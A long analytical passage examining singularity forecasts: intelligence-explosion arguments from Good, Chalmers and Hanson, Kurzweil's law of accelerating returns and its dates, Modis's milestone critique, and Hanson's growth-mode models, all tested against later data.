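He thought an explosion more likely. People have benefited from farming, science and computers, he argued, but could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as a machine could. He also argued that better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to produce during human evolution, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote he called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence about how fast the problem gets harder, but only for natural selection, and only between our ape-like ancestors and us.

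### A worked example

How fast the problem gets harder makes an enormous difference, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a machine needs a year to redesign itself, and each redesign lets it do design work 10 per cent faster. If every redesign takes the same amount of work, the second takes 1/1.1 of a year, or about 11 months, and the third about 10 months. The total is

1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 11 years

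and infinitely many redesigns would fit into those 11 years. Now let each redesign require 15 per cent more work than the one before. The second takes 1.15/1.1 = 1.045 years, the third 1.093, and each one after that is longer still. The total then has no limit. The table gives the years that pass before the machine has finished 10, 50 and 100 redesigns, by which time it designs about 2.6, 117 and 13,800 times as fast as at the start.

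| Extra work in each new redesign | 10 redesigns | 50 redesigns | 100 redesigns | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 years | 10.9 years | 11.0 years | 11 years |
| 5 per cent | 8.2 years | 19.9 years | 21.8 years | 22 years |
| 10 per cent | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | never |
| 15 per cent | 12.3 years | 181 years | 1,853 years | never |

The rows correspond to values of k of 2, about 1.5, 1 and about 0.5 in the growth equation dx/dt = x^k. In the 5 per cent row the work gets harder, but the steps still add up to a finite time, so a sceptic needs to show that the difficulty grows at least as fast as the machine's ability. The early steps would be a poor guide to which row applies, because three redesigns take 2.7 years in the top row and 3.1 in the bottom one.

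### Hanson on easy gains

In the 1998 discussion he organised, Hanson described something very like the top row. Some people, he wrote, picture an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter and finds each step equally hard, so its intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time. He thought real engineers would make the easiest improvements first. Students learn, and even learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but typically more and more slowly.

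He added two cases in which whole societies had become better at thinking. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but they rose at a steady rate. Computers had for decades made engineers much "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, because as the engineers improved, the next chip became harder to design. This matches the 10 per cent row of the table, where the two effects cancel and progress stays exponential.

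In 1996 Yudkowsky sketched an intelligence explosion based on Moore's law. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' time, and the researchers are computers, then successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Hanson replied that doubling the number of people in computer research was unlikely to halve the time to the next doubling. Yudkowsky said that he had meant the sketch as an illustration of feedback, and he later marked the essay obsolete. In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson disputed Vinge's version, which he read as the claim that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He wrote that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that the rate of progress had hardly changed over the past century although computers had become vastly faster.

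The best answer is that all these cases still depended on unimproved human brains. Suppose a chip takes ten months to design, five for calculation and five for human thought. Infinitely fast computers could only halve the time. That limit disappears once machines do the thinking too, so the pace of progress under it cannot show how fast progress would be without it. Finney made a related point on the mailing list, suggesting that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to affect its progress. I.Q. scores are weak evidence for the same reason, because schools improved while brains stayed much the same. But none of this answers Hanson's observation that chips got harder to design, since that difficulty comes from the chips and machine designers would face it too.

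Hanson later used the Flynn effect the other way round, telling Chalmers that if IQs keep rising, people will reach AI++ levels without any AI, so the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce a population of geniuses but nothing as far above us as we are above mice.

### More on slow partners

Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much greater. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and have not made anyone much smarter. A very fast machine would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. To change the world, it would also need money and have to deal with companies and institutions that move at their own pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity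 visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great gains in intelligence spread over years, decades or even centuries.

Chalmers's idea of extendible methods partly answers the point about cognitive scientists, because they have had to work on brains, which nobody can copy, edit and test as a programmer can with software. The point about waiting is harder to dismiss. If every redesign in the top row of the table also needs a month of experiments, which faster thinking cannot shorten, a hundred redesigns take about 19 years instead of 11, and an infinite number take for ever. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made the more general point in the same discussion that a "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always one in the real world.

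But a machine that becomes 10 per cent faster with each monthly redesign still becomes about three times as fast every year. If the experiments for each redesign take a year, it gains at most 10 per cent a year. More's objection therefore rules out infinite speed, which Good never claimed, but it tells us little about the real pace unless we know how long the unavoidable waits are. Yudkowsky's machine avoids most of them at first because it can test changes to its software inside the computer. Vinge told Benford that superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on anyone else's. Neither reply accounts for the time needed to build that infrastructure, and More's doubts about institutions apply fully while it is being built.

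### The premise that carries the argument

The argument depends mostly on Chalmers's third premise, and particularly on the proportionality thesis within it. Someone can accept that people will build a human-level machine, and even a somewhat better one, and still deny that this would lead to anything like an explosion.

The thesis also covers only the size of each gain, not how long each gain takes. Chalmers gets the speed by separately assuming that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. In the bottom row of the table, every redesign brings the full 10 per cent gain, so the gains stay proportionate, but the machine takes about 172 years to become a hundred times as capable. That might satisfy his conclusion, which allows centuries, but it exceeds the limit of "decades" in premise 3, and few people would call it an explosion. The explosion Good describes requires gains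 that keep their size, work that gets harder more slowly than the designers improve, and short waits between steps.

Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument. He thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence. That is good reason to think greater intelligence is possible, but weaker reason to think it is easy to reach. He also has a fallback argument that relies on speed rather than better designs. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in about five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than ours. It would need a great deal of hardware, however, and would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

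## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Good's intelligence explosion begins only when a machine can design its own successor. Kurzweil argues that a slower version of the same feedback has run for billions of years, first in living things and then in technology, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He set out this idea in "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (Kurzweil, 2001) and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). If he is right, the process does not need a special machine to start it, and forecasters can estimate the singularity's date from trends already measured.

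### Feedback and successive S-curves

Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. In the first, people use the products of one round of invention to carry out the next, as when engineers design a chip on computers that contain the previous one. In the second, a technology that does more for each dollar attracts more investment, so its growth rate also rises.

Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm, and holds that growth stays exponential because a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

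Four paradigm changes in about a century make a fifth plausible, but they don't guarantee that it will arrive on time. Demand gives people a reason to look for a replacement, but sometimes they don't find a profitable one. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although passengers would still like shorter flights.

### Why the doubling time shrinks

Kurzweil worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 twentieth-century machines. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

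He explained the curve with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b constants. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

The percentage growth rate is ab, a constant, so this is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which he assumes also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing power that people buy:

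dW/dt = bNV = abNW

The percentage growth rate is now abN, and it rises exponentially along with N. That is the "double" exponential. (The general formula Kurzweil prints at the end of his derivation is a different one, in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

The shrinking doubling time in this model depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that each calculation adds as much knowledge late in the process as early on, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's point that chips became harder to design as engineers improved. The second is that spending keeps growing exponentially. Spending on computers can grow faster than the world economy only for a while, and if it levelled off, the doubling time would stop shrinking.

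Kurzweil's fitted formula, slightly simplified, is

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

and it gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 years |

### The dates 2029 and 2045

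In 2001 Kurzweil defined the singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Unlike Vinge, he thought people could say a good deal about life afterwards, because he expected humans to merge with their machines in a civilisation he still considered human.

To turn this into a date, he needed a threshold. He estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. In the 2005 book he rounded this to 10¹⁶, so ten billion people have about 10²⁶ between them. By the mid-2040s, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computing, a single year's purchases would provide

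10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

or a billion times the power of all human brains. He therefore set the date at 2045. He expected machines to match humanity's total in the early 2030s but did not count that as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly.

Nothing in Kurzweil's calculation makes a billion the right threshold. If he had chosen a million, the date would have come about seven years earlier. He also treats computing power as intelligence in the calculation, although he calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected to get the software mainly by copying the brain's design, using scanners and eventually tiny robots in its blood vessels.

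Kurzweil reached the 2029 date separately. In the book, he predicted that ordinary computers would match the brain's power by about 2020 and that researchers would complete good models of the brain by the mid-2020s. He thought that machines combining that power with those models could pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who questioned them in writing could not tell them from people.

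Kurzweil kept both dates in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated forecast that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029, a much harder test than a written conversation. It also quotes his expectation for 2045, that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He still favours the merger in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), where he describes thinking machines as one of the ways people expand who they are.

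### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's law is about progress in general, although computing is the best-measured part of his case. He supports the wider claim with charts of milestones from the early universe to the internet. Each point is an event, with the time since it happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

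Modis collected the data behind these charts for his own research. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he explains that he grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones. The milestones' dates are averages for clusters of events, counted back from the year 2000, so some look odd.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
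| First stars | 10 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Each milestone is roughly half as far from the present as the one before. If that continued exactly, infinitely many milestones would occur before the year 2000. The pattern is therefore hyperbolic, and its singularity falls on whatever date the chart-maker chose as the present.

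The line also fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On the line, the gaps halve whenever the time left before the chart's "present" halves. A million years before that date, that halving takes half a million years, and it takes ten years only when twenty are left. Kurzweil does say that the acceleration is increasing, but his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, comes from the ten-year doubling. He seems to apply the doubled rate from the first day of each decade. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. Neither figure means much without a way to measure a year of progress.

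Modis raised a more basic doubt, that people may remember recent events better. If important events have always happened at a steady rate, and the chance of one appearing on a list is inversely proportional to its age, then an event 1,000 years old is a tenth as likely to appear as one 100 years old. But there are ten times as many years between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 100 and 1,000, so each tenfold stretch of time supplies the same number of entries. The gaps between entries then grow in proportion to age, which produces the same straight line on the chart even though the rate of events never changed.

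Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the internet was.

Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked convenient events by saying that he used fifteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". Using many lists reduces the influence of one person's taste, but every compiler looked back from roughly the same date, so they could all share the same bias. According to Modis, only twelve of the lists were independent. He had supplied the dates for one of the others, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

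Some of the acceleration in the chart is real, since stone tools changed very slowly for hundreds of thousands of years. But we can't tell from the chart how much of it appears only because people remember recent events better, so the chart adds little to what measured quantities already show.

### A different curve through the same points

Modis accepted the milestones for the sake of forecasting and drew a different conclusion from them. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are about equally important, then

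change = constant / years until the next milestone

so closely spaced milestones bring more change each. He plotted the change against the milestone's number and fitted two curves. One was an exponential. The other was the slope of a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially, peaks and then falls. Both fitted well, except that the exponential overshot the last point.

The logistic curve puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential puts five between 2009 and 2021 and, soon afterwards, one every few days. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) says that none of the five had appeared and takes this as support for the logistic curve.

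This counts against extending the chart's line literally, but less against Kurzweil, who says that growth rates stay finite. The extended line would reach infinity at a finite date, because it rises exponentially with each milestone and the milestones come ever closer together.

The count also depends on who decides what a milestone is. In 2024, Modis wrote that there had been none for 25 years, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. That is ten years before his logistic forecast and fourteen years after the exponential one. He had earlier suggested, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that the milestone forecast for 2033 might include AI, so he was partly right about what it would be. The 2026 paper uses a shorter list of fourteen human milestones and puts the next one at about 2050.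 He now calls the method approximate. His new curve peaks almost exactly at the AI milestone, but the date he gave AI fixes the height of the last point he fitted, so the curve does not independently confirm that change is about to slow.

Modis also suggests that slowing population growth may explain the peak in his complexity curve. The yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the curve did, which is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. He cites Hanson's argument that a falling population means less innovation, but admits that matching curves do not prove a cause.

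### Whether the ceiling is near

Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws mainly on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity, neither of which gets used up. He grants that matter and energy limit computing, but expects this limit to take effect only in a couple of centuries, long after the singularity.

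Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually forms one large S-curve, which levels off too. He tried to estimate how far away the ceiling is. He argues that a process cannot seriously affect society before it has completed about a tenth of its growth, so one that already does has at most about fourteen times further to go.

Computing breaks that rule. Large companies and governments already depended on computers in 1960, and by Kurzweil's formula the computing power that $1,000 could buy rose about 80-million-fold between then and 2000. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from its level around 2012, when Intel's Poulson processor had 3.1 billion, but Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. American oil output, another of his examples, fell after 1970 much as an S-curve requires, but it passed its old peak in 2018 after drillers adopted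 fracking. Modis is right that every real exponential ends, but he has no reliable way to tell when, and Kurzweil's forecast requires growth to continue for only a few more decades.

In the 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko asked why people choose to measure computing. He said they had first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and turned to computer memory and speed after each of these had slowed or people had lost interest in it. He argued that people notice a quantity when it is growing fastest, often just before it peaks, and then see all of history as preparation for it. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

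Computing has grown enormously since Chislenko wrote, and he did not show that it was about to peak. But a forecaster who picks a trend because it is growing fast has probably picked one that will slow down.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued that his clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to disprove.

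One of its examples was Kurzweil's claim that computers would disappear. *Accelerating Intelligence* predicted this for 2009 and said that glasses and contact lenses would by then write images directly onto our retinas. If "disappear" only means that computers became small and common, he was right, but almost everyone else predicted that too. The prediction about retinal displays is specific enough to judge, and it did not come true.

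His predictions about hardware are easier to check:

| Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | About three years late |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Too early, though progress has slowed |
| Computers read and model written documents | By the 2010s | Roughly right by 2020 |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2023 | Well short |

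The last row matters most for 2045. Nvidia launched its RTX 4090 graphics card in 2022 at $1,599. It does about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or up to 1,321 trillion of the low-precision kind that neural networks can use. Per $1,000, that is 24 to 385 times less than Kurzweil forecast. Nvidia's GTX 580, launched in 2010 at $499, did about 1.6 trillion. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled every three years between the two cards, or every year and a half when counting low-precision work for the newer card only. The comparison is rough because it uses only two products, but both doubling times are well above the roughly one year or less that his formula requires.

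Kurzweil wrote that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's power would move his dates by only a few years. That is true only while doubling times are very short. Reaching 10²⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 from the more generous 2022 figure would take about 37 more doublings. At a year and a half each, that would take until about 2077.

Higher spending or better software could make up some of the difference, and the software approach to Kurzweil's 2029 target has already changed. The makers of the leading systems train them on huge amounts of text and other data instead of copying the brain. This resembles a second approach Kurzweil mentioned in 2001, when he predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's literature.

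## Hanson's history of growth as a sequence of exponential eras

Kurzweil took his dates from computing, which has grown much faster than the rest of the economy. Hanson instead used world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He argued that over two million years it had grown at a few steady exponential rates, with a sudden jump from each to the next. He calls each long era of steady growth a growth mode and each jump between modes a singularity, and he asks whether there will be another.

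### Why farming and industry count as singularities

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson defines a singularity as an "overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by "uneven and dizzyingly rapid change". The definition does not refer to superhuman minds or require anything to become infinite. Applying it requires knowing the earlier trend, so Hanson starts with growth rates.

During roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, our ancestors' numbers rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million. If growth was steady, they doubled every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has come to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. Each change took much less time than the old economy needed to double, a few thousand years for farming and a few centuries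 for industry. Someone in 8000 BC who extended the hunters' trend would have been badly wrong long before the population was due to double again.

Hanson had a general reason to find such jumps surprising. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. Gains should average out further across the many machines in an industry and the many industries in an economy, making growth smoothest for the world as a whole. Most innovations fit this expectation. Hanson lists fire, writing, computers and plastics among those that changed how people lived without changing the growth rate of their era, so whatever started farming and industry must have been far more powerful.

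### Two million years of world product

Hanson made the statistical case in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He revised the paper several times, and the figures below are from the 3 May 2000 version unless another date appears.

Hanson's data came mainly from the economist Brad De Long. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. Nobody recorded incomes in the distant past, so he inferred them from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices, and De Long assumed that the same relation held earlier. In a 2014 reprint at Equitable Growth, he joked that this was making data up "out of thin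 air".

De Long also adjusted for new goods. About three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so in his preferred series he multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by four. He called this step "somewhat arbitrary" and published a second series without it. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800. World product rose 37-fold during the twentieth century with the adjustment and 19-fold without it.

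Hanson used the preferred series but replaced De Long's oldest figures, which came from a single 1960 source, with two newer population estimates of ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 estimates of world product. Only the two new ones are from before 10,000 BC, although that time makes up more than 99 per cent of the period the series covers.

### A sum of exponentials

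Other researchers had fitted hyperbolic curves to human history, and many historians had described it informally as a series of eras. Hanson believed he was the first to fit the eras formally. The simplest way to do it is to add several exponentials together:

world product = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has a fixed starting size A and a fixed doubling time T. A term with a short doubling time can begin too small to notice and still end up larger than all the others. While one term is much larger than the rest, the total grows at nearly that term's rate.

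Hanson found that he needed four terms. He published each speed-up as a power of two, which the table converts to a plain multiple.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.7 |
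| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 times | 7.5 |
| No name | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | over 6.3 |

Hanson added the first row, which is not part of the fit, as a comparison from before there was any human economy. The weight of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years since animals became common, and brains have also grown relative to bodies. Together these trends have doubled the size of the largest brain about every 34 million years. Hanson admitted that brain size isn't directly comparable to world product.

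He reported an average error of 1.8 per cent for this model and 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These can't be average percentage gaps between the curve and the data. De Long's world product falls by 19 per cent between 1100 and 1300, while Hanson's curve rises by more than 16 per cent, and a few such mismatches are enough to push the average gap over 2 per cent. Hanson fitted his curves by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of world product. If the reported percentages are averages of those squares, a typical miss is about 14 per cent for his model and over 30 per cent for the hyperbola. His model would still fit much better than the hyperbola, but far less closely than an average error of 1.8 per cent implies.

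### Sharp and gradual transitions

The mode with a 58-year doubling time bothered Hanson because he could not connect it with any historical era. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum changes too quickly from farming to industry. So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists use to describe how well one thing can stand in for another, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

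C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a determines how abruptly growth changes between them. If a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. If a is very large, C is nearly equal to whichever of x and y is bigger, so the growth rate switches almost at once.

It is easier to see what a does from the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode is

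w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

and it depends on the relative size of the two modes as follows:

| Size of new mode | Weight if a = 2.4 | Weight if a = 1 | Weight if a = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the old | 0.4% | 9% | 45% |
| Equal to the old | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the old | 99.6% | 91% | 55% |

With a high power, the new mode hardly affects growth until it is about as large as the old one, and then it takes over. With a power near zero, it speeds up growth while it is still small, but the old mode goes on holding growth back long after the new one has passed it. (Hanson describes a = 0 as the case where the two growth rates add up. As a falls towards zero, the growth rate in his formula actually approaches the average of the two.)

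The CES version needs only three exponentials, and has the same number of adjustable parameters as the sum of four. Its average error is 1.7 per cent, and its total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller. This is the version Hanson preferred:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) | unknown |
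| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

With these numbers, the weight on farming rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, a tiny fraction of the hunters' doubling time. The same rise in the weight on industry takes about 430 years, nearly half the farmers' doubling time, and is only about halfway complete. Hanson read the powers as evidence about how the modes interacted. He thought farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made equipment for farms.

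The last row strangely implies that the world economy will eventually double every 6.3 years, which it has never done, and that industry would not overtake the older mode until 2020. When Hanson circulated a draft, Finney (2000) asked in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* whether farming could still be producing more than industry. He also doubted the 6.3 years, pointing out that American share prices had doubled only about every 15 to 20 years for most of the century.

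In the May version, Hanson granted that "farming" and "industry" could not be read literally, because much of the modern economy outside farming would then have to belong to the old mode. He looked for something that had already been doubling every 6 to 15 years when the economy as a whole doubled only once a century. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, and the number of American engineers every 10. So he suggested that the new mode might be the way specialists pass on written knowledge, and the old one the slower spread of seeds and tools from place to place. He said the evidence for this was weak. This interpretation also makes the model harder to test, because nobody publishes figures for how much of world product comes from each mode.

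Hanson's simplest explanation for why an economy capable of faster growth did not grow faster from the start is that each mode of growth needs a minimum scale. Farming may require a certain density of people, and industry a certain number of farmers. Many processes grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match it.

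### Doubling every week or two

Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. The forecast is a division. If industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, the three speed-ups in the CES table give:

- 2,300 ÷ 246 = 9 days, if the next jump is like the one from hunting to farming
- 2,300 ÷ 152 = 15 days, if it is like the one from brains to hunting
- 2,300 ÷ 144 = 16 days, if it is like the one from farming to industry

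Hanson gave these as 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, and called the estimate "remarkably precise". The precision depends on his choice of model. If he had used the sum of four exponentials, which fits nearly as well, he would have divided 15 years by speed-ups of 270, 150, 15 and 4. That gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, a range of about three weeks to four years. His first public forecast, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998), had a similarly wide range. He predicted a doubling time between one month and four years, beginning within the next 50 years or so.

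The date is much less certain than the speed. Hanson asked when the industrial mode would end if it lasted for as many doublings as an earlier mode, and the answer depends on what one counts:

| Model and what it counts | Dates for the next jump | Date if industry lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four, doublings of world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
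| CES, doublings of the mode itself | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. They included the CES dates of 1976 and 1996, because industry had already doubled world product more often than hunting or farming had. The last row avoids this problem by starting the count in 2020. Farming's own term doubled 7.6 times while it dominated, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years take about 48 years, giving a date of 2067. Choosing the last row therefore keeps the predicted date in the future, but there is no reason in the data to prefer it over the other two.

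Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials gives a 35-fold rise in world product over the next century, compared with a 37-fold rise in De Long's series. The CES model gives only a 22-fold rise because it dates the industrial takeover to 2060 instead of 2020, but it gives almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

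This is a better test than most long-range forecasters attempt, and the agreement on 6.3 years is striking because world product in De Long's data was doubling only about every 26 years at the end of the nineteenth century. But Hanson chose the number of modes and the CES formula after seeing the twentieth century, so the test isn't a true forecast. The model he preferred also did worse in the test than the one he rejected.

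If a jump came, it would be sudden even if its power, *a*, were as low as in the industrial transition. The time a new mode takes to gain weight depends on *a* multiplied by the difference between the two growth rates, which here is enormous. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight would go from 10 to 90 per cent in three years, compared with 430 years for industry. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, shared an essay in which Hanson imagined such a transition year by year. Growth is 6 per cent in 2039 and 2040, and its rise in 2041 is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. It then reaches 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046. The economy grows about 28-fold over those last five years, but a cautious observer might still mistake the first two for an ordinary boom.

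### The "week to a month" of 2008

The best-known version of the forecast, in the IEEE Spectrum article, is that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, so an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But a speedup of that size would actually reduce a 15-year doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

The 2004 essay suggests an explanation, because Hanson distinguishes two growth rates in it. The observed doubling time is about 15 years, which is 60 times as fast as farming. The CES model says the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, or 150 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives 38 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 9 days, which is roughly a week to a month. The article therefore seems to take its starting point from the model and one of its speed-ups, the factor of 60,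 from the observed rate, while quoting only the observed doubling time. Hanson has not explained the figure in these terms, but another number in the article is also consistent with the model. He says that industry has doubled 10 times so far, and that if it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next jump should come by around 2075. Six more doublings would take until 2098 at 15 years each, but only until about 2076 in the CES model, where growth keeps speeding up.

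Hanson could use either rate if he used it consistently. The observed 15 years, with speed-ups of 60 and 250, gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. The model's 6.3 years, with speed-ups of 144 and 246, gives between 9 and 16 days. The gap matters little to someone deciding whether to take the idea seriously, because an economy that doubled every three months would still grow 16-fold in a year. But it does show how much the headline figure depends on a doubling time that no one has observed.

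### Growth since 2000

That doubling time can now be compared with a quarter of a century of new data. In the CES model, the two modes have equal weight in 2020, whatever the value of a, so growth in that year is the average of their separate rates. Farming's doubling time of 909 years corresponds to growth of 0.08 per cent a year, and industry's 6.3 years to 11.0 per cent, so the average is about 5.5 per cent.

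The world economy has not grown nearly that fast. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts world growth at 3.3 per cent in 2024. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports IMF figures of 3.5 per cent for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1 per cent for 2026. The year 2020 is not a useful test because the pandemic shrank the world economy.

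Official figures leave out De Long's adjustment for new goods, so a fair comparison has to add it. If new goods have kept adding value at the same pace since 2000, the recent growth rates become about 4 per cent, still well below the 5.7 per cent the model implies for the mid-2020s. A comparison over a longer period is less sensitive to single years. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that published a study of long-run growth by David Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With the adjustment, it rose by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 2.7 in the CES model and 2.4 in the sum of four exponentials.

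The table compares average growth rates over a longer period. The models' rates are calculated from Hanson's published parameters. All the rates are continuous, so they are slightly lower than the equivalent annual percentages.

| Period | World product, with new goods | CES model | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
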